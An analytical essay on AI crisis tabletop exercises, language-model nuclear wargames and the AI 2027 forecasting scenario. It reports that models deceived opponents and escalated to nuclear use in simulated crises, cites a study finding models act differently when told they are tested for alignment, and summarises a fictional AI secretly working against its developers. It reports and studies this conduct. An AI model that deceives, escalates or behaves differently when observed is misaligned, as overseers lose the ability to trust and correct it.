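**The biological scenario** has the largest published sample. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create. It causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players argued over whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them altogether, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely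 to misuse them. They ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Shenk and colleagues also see a need for closer monitoring of how the weapons spread, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

In April 2026 RAND also published a report on a scenario set outside government. According to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page about the report, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders dealing with challenges that AI had caused. Two months later, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) offered fuller advice for such leaders, based on observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review. It recommends that AI developers maintain separate risk teams and document safety cases, which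 are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Large purchasers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, and employers and unions could plan for workers whose jobs change.

### The European sessions

RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members.

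In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that built it. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, but the government also has some power over it. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights. Anyone can download and run this model, so pressure on the first company can no longer stop the attacks.

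The scriptwriters, not the officials, made the government lose its leverage, so the sessions are not evidence that open-weight models will undo real governments' controls, although other evidence might show this. The sessions show how officials behave when their main policy tool stops working.

Shamir and colleagues list six priorities for preparation, based on different kinds of evidence. They call for agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis because officials in the exercises, lacking such thresholds, spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The call for a systematic review of cyber defences rests on the officials' knowledge of their own countries, where agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were. A government could quickly check that claim by asking its agencies for the assessment.

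Shamir and colleagues also report that specific advice to the people most at risk "was found more useful" than broad warnings or silence. The sessions could not test this, because no hospital or power company received either kind of message. The finding is the officials' opinion, and it is sensible, but researchers who study disaster warnings could supply much better evidence. Nor could the sessions test the report's conclusion that international negotiations are too slow for a crisis, because no foreign government took part.

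### From a remark to a recommendation

The lists of capabilities and playbooks are the analysts' work as much as the players'. Note-takers record what the players say they need and what the discussion seems to imply they need. Analysts who watched the sessions then decide which judgements mattered most. In two Robot Insurgency sessions, for example, players talked about how the public might react. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to track the public's mood and its perception of the threat. They may be right, but they inferred this need from the discussion; the players didn't state it.

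A report's summary can also differ slightly from its body. The body of the Robot Insurgency report attributes the case for secure communications to participants in one of the four sessions. The summary lists secure communications among the priorities and attributes the view to "many participants". Both statements could be true, because one session had up to 14 players, but a reader of the summary would probably assume the concern was general.

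The format also affects the advice players give. RAND wanted to learn what information, capabilities and playbooks players wanted, and people thinking about what they lack will usually come up with something. The designers also argue that American policy on AGI will probably develop more through crises than through rules made in advance. That assumption is defensible and explains why they built the exercises around crisis meetings. But in this format players arrive after the damage has begun and, unless they backcast, have little reason to discuss preventing it. If such sessions produce little advice about limiting AI development, that doesn't show that officials oppose limits.

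Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth session, which had no analysts. The other three sessions had six officials among 39 players. Smith and colleagues report these numbers in full, but they don't say whether the officials' session reached different conclusions from the others. They also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion, so any difference might have come from those changes.

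Repetition helps answer one kind of question, namely how comparable groups react to a particular briefing. If only half of all such groups would raise some concern unprompted, four in a row would all raise it by chance about 6 per cent of the time, but ten in a row would do so only about once in a thousand. Ten agreeing sessions are therefore good evidence of a typical reaction, provided that the facilitator did not lead the groups to the concern.

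Running more sessions does not show whether the crisis will happen, because officials who are told that an AI has escaped will discuss much the same things whether the real chance of an escape is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Smith and colleagues set the attack in their scenario in late 2025 and early 2026, and none occurred. This doesn't count against their report, which made no forecast. By the same reasoning, the players' unanimity is not evidence that the scenario will happen.

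A recommendation to spend money therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fitting shutdown switches to robots and vehicles would cost $10 billion and have a 50 per cent chance of working, and that working switches would prevent $500 billion of damage in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. The switches would be worth their cost only if the chance of such a crisis were more than 4 per cent. The sessions provide no estimate of that chance or of the other three figures. Players also raised concerns about the security of the switches and about civil rights.

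A government could reasonably follow some of the advice even if it thought a robot insurgency very unlikely. A back channel to China would take few resources. Disease surveillance would help against natural outbreaks, and backup systems would help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm. The government would need much stronger evidence before putting a remote shutdown switch in every delivery robot.

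Smith and colleagues are mostly careful about this. They call their report an "initial view" and say that the listed capabilities "may be worthy" of investment. A footnote defers any judgement about the best policies until they have analysed enough sessions of a single scenario. They also plan to rerun the scenario with players who already have the missing capabilities, such as fast attribution, to see whether these help. This would be a useful test of how the capabilities affect discussions, and could show that players with better information still cannot agree. But the scriptwriters would decide whether a capability worked in the game, so the exercise could not show that it would work against a real attack.

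Girven says the goal of the exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", which fits their design. But he also calls the sessions a "growing empirical base" and says they show "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". The sessions can be an empirical base for studying how people talk and decide under pressure. Measuring the quality of their decisions is harder, because it requires a standard for good decisions, and nobody learns which decisions were good in a session without consequences.

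Cibralic and colleagues report a "clear finding" from the literature, interviews and games that businesses and civil society are well suited to managing AI risks. They call their findings "early", and their advice does not rest on the exercises alone. But the exercises add little support for the claim that an insurer's safety requirements would make AI companies safer. The experience of insurers in other industries would test that claim more directly.

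Caveats often disappear when other people summarise a report. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), an entry on a website that condenses policy research, states that the exercises "revealed that containing advanced AI capabilities is likely infeasible". Ten discussions of an invented pandemic could show that many participants believed this. They could not show whether containment is feasible, because that depends on how the technology spreads, and the scenario assumed from the start that several groups would be racing to obtain it.

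### Other official and company exercises

Canada's government used scenarios without a crisis meeting. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day event in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that they considered. In the mildest, AI stops improving. In another, it is powerful but falls short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability: several rival systems under human control, a single controlled system, or systems that nobody controls.

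Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside temporarily and consider of the scenarios, "What if they occurred?" The organisers picked scenarios that would bring out neglected dangers, so readers can't infer the probability of superintelligence from its presence in three of the five. The report nevertheless makes much bolder recommendations than RAND's. It recommends that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years and prevent anyone from developing either until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

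Cass-Beggs and da Mota support the first recommendation by citing the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists. This evidence comes from outside the workshop, as it should, and it may well be enough to justify preparing. A worldwide ban on development until further notice is a far more drastic step. Justifying it requires evidence about how large the danger is, whether governments could enforce the ban, and what the world would lose by waiting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and say the report is not meant to be authoritative, which is hard to reconcile with recommending a ban.

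The Canadian and American advice probably differs partly because the formats differed. RAND's players had to deal with AI agents that had already escaped, whereas the Canadian participants were looking ahead to 2030 and still had time to prevent an escape.

The US Army held a half-day exercise with technology companies in 2026. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes the scenario, in which an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The organisers asked participants to identify existing AI tools that would help. Participants were unlikely to recommend more human defenders, because the scenario assumed a threat too fast for humans and the participants included companies from the AI industry. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the Army then planned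 to begin fielding and testing two possible sets of AI agents. Testing is the right next step, because a trial on a network can expose failures that a discussion would miss.

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios, in which the public and politicians turn on them after an AI catastrophe. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, compared the exercises to the Pentagon's war games. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) reported that the disaster the executives have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that disables banking or the internet.

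The exercises are private, so outsiders cannot tell who plays the public or how a referee decides what an angry legislature does. A company may also be rehearsing how to protect itself, which is a different aim from preparing a country. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) also reports that AI leaders regard a major incident caused by AI as inevitable within 6 to 12 months. Events by October 2027 will prove this forecast right or wrong, unlike anything executives say while playing out the aftermath.

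## Wargames in which language models play the states

Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises both need a group of people for every session. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a president at any hour, and organisers can restart the game with one assumption changed. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expect AI players to allow hundreds of games in hours instead of dozens over months, with a fuller record of the reasoning behind each move. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Military organisations already use language models in open-ended wargames, where players may try anything they can describe, according to Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*

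Repeating a wargame reduces only random error. A thousand runs would show how often one AI model uses nuclear weapons in one set-up, to within about three percentage points. But if that model is more aggressive than any real leader, extra runs would not correct the bias. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who repeatedly weighs the same steak with a thumb on the scales and gets a precise but wrong answer.

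A language model can both play a state and referee the game, a combination that human games usually avoid. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the players decided what to attempt and a facilitator decided what happened. Suppose a model playing a navy orders an inspection of a tanker and then, as referee, decides whether the crew resists. If its training inclines it to expect resistance, that expectation shapes both the order and the outcome, and nobody else in the game is there to question it. Matlin (2026), writing with Mark Riedl in *Position*, treats this double role as a central danger of such games.

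### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. The games used seven crisis scenarios, ranging from a test of an alliance's credibility to a regime's fight for survival.

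In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then announced a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The program had a small probability of replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

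Payne adapted the 30 actions from the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. He described the actions to the models in words and gave each action a numerical score. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting line 0, and nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, 125 or more. Scores for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons began at 450, and scores for threatening strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland began at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

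At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games and strategic threats in 76 per cent. Payne's main text gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which is a milder measure. Both figures can be correct, because Payne's breakdown by model implies that 32 of the 42 sides in the tournament crossed the tactical threshold.

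| AI model | Wins and losses against rivals, no deadline | Wins and losses against rivals, with a deadline | Sides that crossed the tactical threshold | Sides that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |

Nuclear threats rarely worked; the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The models also deceived one another. Claude usually carried out the low-level actions it signalled, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced.

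How the scenario was framed mattered most for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, its median peak on the ladder was 175, and it lost every game against a rival. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it crossed the tactical threshold every time. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may be dangerous with one. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

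As in Intelligence Rising, the organiser's rules partly determined the results. Accidents could only escalate a crisis, and they occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three all-out wars. Every game also had a winner, so a model that made concessions moved closer to losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the scoring could also explain their reluctance to concede.

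Payne's test of power transition theory has a more serious problem. The theory holds that war becomes more likely when a rising state catches up with a declining one, partly because leaders feel they must act before their chance passes. Payne counts the models' talk of a closing window as support for the theory. In one game, though, Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude was repeating an idea from its instructions, so its statement is not independent support for the theory.

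*Age of LLM* (2026), a study of language models playing a strategy game, withdraws its earlier finding of a "failure of deterrence" because the game's mechanics, including secret missile launches, had largely produced it.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie blame the text that language models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they express their doubts in private, where they never reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it is the judgement of two specialists, who did not test it.

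Payne's study and *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had led League and Dawson to expect escalation. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second case, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

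League and Dawson hypothesize that escalation depends on the goals a game sets and not on a built-in tendency of the AI models. They ran each case only a few times and say they cannot tell the explanations apart. If, for example, the second and third cases had three runs each, and three of the six runs went nuclear for reasons unrelated to Red's goal, all three would still fall in the third case one time in 20. League and Dawson also don't say whether Red kept its extra weapons in the third case, so the goal may have mattered only in combination with those weapons.

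League and Dawson's games also differed from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. A menu with many nuclear options may make those options seem normal. League and Dawson therefore propose keeping the scenario and the AI model version fixed while varying the source of the goals and the form of the moves. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would get 75, enough to estimate its escalation rate to within about 11 percentage points and to detect an effect as large as the one they think they saw.

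Payne's results suggest that how a language model plays depends partly on the game and partly on which model it is. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenarios changed. Under the same rules and without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually stayed below the nuclear threshold, while Claude escalated far above it.

The language of the prompt can change a model's decisions in a wargame. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave AI models the same nine rounds of worsening conflict between two invented countries and asked them only for the tenth move, so earlier choices could not explain any difference. Claude models launched nuclear weapons much less often when the prompt was in Japanese, while five other models showed no effect of language. A planner who ran the wargame only in English would not see this difference.

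### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia and fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve countries played NATO. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and included a penalty for escalation. A gamemaster checked ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. Afterwards the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged how realistic the moves were.

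The experts recognised much of Russia's behaviour as ChatGPT played it. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the argument in public. The experts thought the mixture of pressure and deniability was typical of Russia.

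They also found ChatGPT's Russia too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move, and it never approached another head of state directly. Its orders went through without the delays, corruption and false reports that hamper the real Russian state. ChatGPT also made factual mistakes, such as basing a "scientific safety zone" on a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one, and offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

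This caution is the opposite of what Payne found, and Wolfe attributes it partly to the prompt's penalty for escalation. That fits League and Dawson's suspicion that designers build in much of the models' behaviour, although the difference may also arise because ChatGPT 4.0 was older than Payne's three systems.

Wolfe reports that ChatGPT was good at forcing the kind of difficult choices a human opponent would. No human team played Russia for comparison, and the experts could judge only whether the moves looked Russian. Wolfe accepts that the accuracy of such behaviour is hard to validate. The proposed remedy includes writing sensitivity to humiliation and a taste for brinkmanship into the prompt. The experts would then probably rate the result as more realistic because it matched what they had asked for, so their approval would not be new evidence about the Kremlin. This may not matter much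 for practice, since officers can learn from arguing about a bogus legal claim whether a person or a model invented it.

### Matlin and Riedl's demand for a safety case

Matlin and Riedl argue that a wargame that relies on language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response unless it has an auditable safety case (one whose evidence outsiders can check). Ordinary benchmarks, which score AI models on set tasks, cannot show that such a game is safe to rely on, and a game cannot serve as its own safety case. Matlin and Riedl also name five failure modes.

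A defence ministry would be engaged in *decision laundering* if it had already decided to move troops, adjusted a game until the AI opponent backed down, and then presented that decision as the game's finding. Its officials would no longer have to defend the choice as their own. Hodges objected to the same thing when analysts let a model produce a figure for an arms treaty.

*Adjudication opacity* means that nobody can see why a move succeeded or failed. An AI referee might rule that a blockade collapses within a week, then rule the opposite when someone rewords the order. Payne published the code of the nuclear game, so readers can at least inspect the rule that governs accidents.

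*Role collapse* occurs when an AI model stops behaving like the actor it is supposed to play. ChatGPT came close to this when, playing Russia, it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment. The proposal served no clear Russian aim and would have suited almost any government.

*Escalation-through-adjudication* happens when the referee makes a crisis worse than the players did. Suppose one side orders a warning shot and the AI referee writes that it killed eleven sailors. The other side retaliates for the deaths, and an analyst later records that the players chose war.

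Language models playing states can show a *failure of strategic imagination*, giving planners moves already in the historical record instead of new ones. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. This also weakens the obvious test of AI players, whether they reproduce past crises, because a model can repeat the outcome of a crisis it has read about.

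League and Dawson would hold AI players to a lower standard than Matlin and Riedl would. They think AI players should be compared with human players, who are also biased, rather than with perfection. They have a point, since governments use human wargames without any safety case. But human players differ from one another and organisers can question them afterwards, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same bias and its account of its reasoning may be false. The demand for a safety case seems right when officials cite a game's result as evidence. It is excessive when a planner only takes an idea from a game, then finds support for it elsewhere.

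The two sides agree that these wargames can also help show how AI systems would advise decision-makers. Matlin and Riedl want open-ended wargames to serve as stress tests for AI systems that influence decisions. Payne considers it essential to understand how AI models do and do not imitate human strategy, in preparation for a world in which they shape such decisions. League and Dawson expect people and AI systems to make these decisions together. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a language model can replace an expert player, because it bears no grudges and doesn't forget things as people do. This is a good objection to using AI models in place of people, but it matters less when the purpose is to find out what an AI adviser would recommend.

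### Which rules on military AI the games could support

Findings about how particular AI models behave in a game can support rules about testing. A defence ministry could require its staff to test any AI adviser as they intend to use it, with and without deadlines, with different goals and in every working language, and to test it again after each update. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studied AI models in a simple three-player game, includes a duty of re-certification because its findings describe only the seven versions it tested.

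Under such a rule, a serious failure would be a good reason to reject a system, but a clean record would not be enough to approve one. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it examined became less willing to start a war when told they were being tested for alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend).

The games also lend some support to a rule that only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of Payne's 21 games. Nobody can turn that into a probability for a real system, but a legislator doesn't need a precise one when a single mistake could kill millions of people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states won't hand the decision to AI anyway, because opponents could manipulate the system's inputs and there is too little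 data to train it on. If so, states would give up little by accepting the rule, and rules about AI that advises commanders or leaves them less time to decide would matter more.

A rule that let planners use AI players instead of human specialists to predict a rival's response would be justified only if the games show how governments would behave. The same is true of an automated alert system whose thresholds came from simulated reactions. The evidence suggests that the games don't show this. Nuclear-armed states have been through many crises since 1945 without using the weapons, and Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in the simulation remarkably high by historical standards. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Studies of human role-play as a forecasting method can't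 validate games played by language models, because their players were people.

Neither claim covers a government that takes advice from AI. To study that, organisers could give an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of their groups of officials and compare the two halves' decisions. If officials usually ignored reckless advice, testing the adviser alone would exaggerate the danger. If they followed it under time pressure, that would be a reason to require officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

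## AI 2027: a scenario published with a forecasting model

Unlike the organisers of a wargame, the AI Futures Project decided everything that happens in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It also published the forecasting model used to calculate the scenario's dates so that outsiders could check it. Two readers did, and the corrections they prompted moved one of the model's central dates by more than two years.

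AI 2027 consists of a month-by-month story, simulation code, and five research supplements on computing power, the arrival of key AI capabilities, takeoff, the goals of AI systems, and security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI models to speed up its research. In early 2026 the models make its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they otherwise would. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By the autumn the company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. Someone leaks their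 memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In one ending the committee keeps using it and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity, while in the other the committee slows down and humans stay in control.

### What its writers said it was

The writers stated that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that neither ending was a recommendation. They called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go, but argued that it was still worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. A wargame, unlike a prediction, can be useful training even if events never resemble it. The writers hoped that the story would work both as training and as a prediction, and much of the later argument about it comes from readers who judged it as one or the other.

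The year in the title was their modal year, the single likeliest one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought success as likely as not, were later. For an AI that codes better than any human, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecast might give 10 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50 per cent. A footnote gave the later medians at publication, and in November 2025 the project added a plainer note near the top of the page.

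The writers were more confident about the earlier parts of the story. They based the events up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends. After that, AI starts to change the speed of research, and they thought the story's 2027 progress could happen up to about five times slower or faster. Their tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last point in the story that feels at all close to a robust prediction. The scheming AI, the government committee and both endings come later.

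### The original timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will build a *superhuman coder*, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, at 30 times the speed. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power.

The simpler of their two methods extends a trend that METR measured. METR gave AI models tasks and recorded how long the same tasks took skilled people. An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80 per cent. The calculation starts from 15 minutes, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

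Each forecaster then chose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central figure was a month and a half of work, about 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's was higher, at ten years of work or about 16 doublings, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

The next input is the doubling time. METR's data suggested seven months since 2019 but three and a half since 2024, and the forecasters chose a central estimate of 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9. They were unsure whether this pace would hold, so they divided the simulation into three branches. In the exponential branch, every doubling takes equally long. In the superexponential branch, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and in the subexponential branch it takes 10 per cent more. Lifland gave the branches weights of 45, 45 and 10 per cent, in that order,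 and Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10.

The program then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal AI models are better than their released ones. It also shortens the remaining time because AI helps researchers along the way. This adjustment applies to every branch, so even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecast is the spread of results from repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges.

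The other method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close each gap between those tasks and real work. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates included 18 months for learning to do longer tasks, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 3 for handling large codebases and 5.5 for anything the forecasters had missed. These estimates are mostly judgement, and they differed between forecasters. For working without feedback, Jurkovic estimated 3 months, while forecasters from FutureSearch, a company the project asked for independent estimates, estimated 18.3.

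| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Gaps method | Final forecast, allowing for other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The table gives median dates for a superhuman coder. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explained that it made its final adjustment because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not prioritize superhuman coding. A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* raised a more basic objection to the gaps method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so researchers discover new gaps whenever AI closes the known ones. The allowance for missed gaps is meant to cover this, but nobody has data on how large it should be.

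### Why shrinking doubling times force an early date

In the superexponential branch, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months however large *n* is, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counted from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, and the formula gives no meaningful answer for later dates.

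The following table applies the central inputs and leaves out the adjustments for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

| Starting time horizon | Target time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10 per cent less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
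| 15 minutes | 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, making the target a hundred times harder adds only four months. Starting from an AI that can do only 15 nanoseconds of human work, effectively none, adds eight months. A forecaster who chooses this branch has therefore nearly settled the date before considering how good AI is now or how good it needs to become.

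Two inputs do matter, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 2.5 months instead of 4.5, the limit falls to 25 months, and if it takes 9 months, the limit rises to 90. If each doubling is 5 per cent shorter instead of 10, the limit is 90 months, and at 15 per cent it is 30. The original program drew the length of the first doubling from a range but fixed the percentage at 10. Lifland made the percentage uncertain too in an update a month after publication.

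Fewer than half of the runs used the superexponential branch, but it still made the overall median earlier. If all of Lifland's superexponential runs finished before the rest, they would account for 45 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median, and the fastest ninth of the exponential runs would account for the other five. The headline date would then be a poor guide to when Lifland expected a typical exponential run to finish.

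### titotal's critique and the project's reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. In December the AI Futures Project answered in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. "Superexponential" describes any curve that rises faster than an exponential, and there are infinitely many of those. titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. With eleven data points, the choice between them has to rest on some other argument, and titotal thought that the forecasters had hardly given one.

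The project conceded that its thinking on this had been underdeveloped, but argued that it should have given the superexponential branch more than 45 per cent. It reasoned that an AI able to do everything a human expert can do, at an acceptable success rate, has an infinite time horizon because there is no limit to the length of task it can complete. If such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. METR's researchers had made the same point. The project added that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learnt these well enough for a year's work should need little more for two years' work.

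These are good reasons to expect doublings to get shorter at some stage, but they don't establish that each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, or that the shortening starts at 15 minutes. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect would become substantial only for tasks lasting weeks or months. Lifland also estimated how hard different doublings would be, before looking at what the estimates implied for the model. They implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last among shorter tasks and about 30 per cent less among longer ones. Lifland concluded that the published curve was too aggressive at short time horizons relative to long ones, but kept its form, having found no better curve that was similarly simple.

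The project replied to the absurd result about nanoseconds that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should start with slower ones. Lowering the starting time horizon should therefore also mean lengthening the first doubling. Under the 10 per cent rule, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the formula would no longer give an early date. This is a fair defence of the formula's logic, but it also confirms that the date comes from the pace and the shrinkage assumed at the start, which were the inputs with the least evidence.

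**The program also contained a mistake.** titotal ran the model backwards to check it against the past and found it implied that AI had been slowing researchers down in 2022. The error was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. In Lifland's central case, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when superhuman coders arrived. Lifland meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway between those points, but the program produced 3.06 because it interpolated the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1. This was a failure of verification, whereas whether 10 per cent is the right shrinkage is a question of validation. Fixing the mistake delayed the median by about nine months.

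Some of the published material also did not match the program. The supplement described fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used that fit and instead used dates the forecasters had entered. The forecasters replied that they had adjusted the fit by judgement and had listed the resulting dates, but they agreed that the explanation was unclear and rewrote it.

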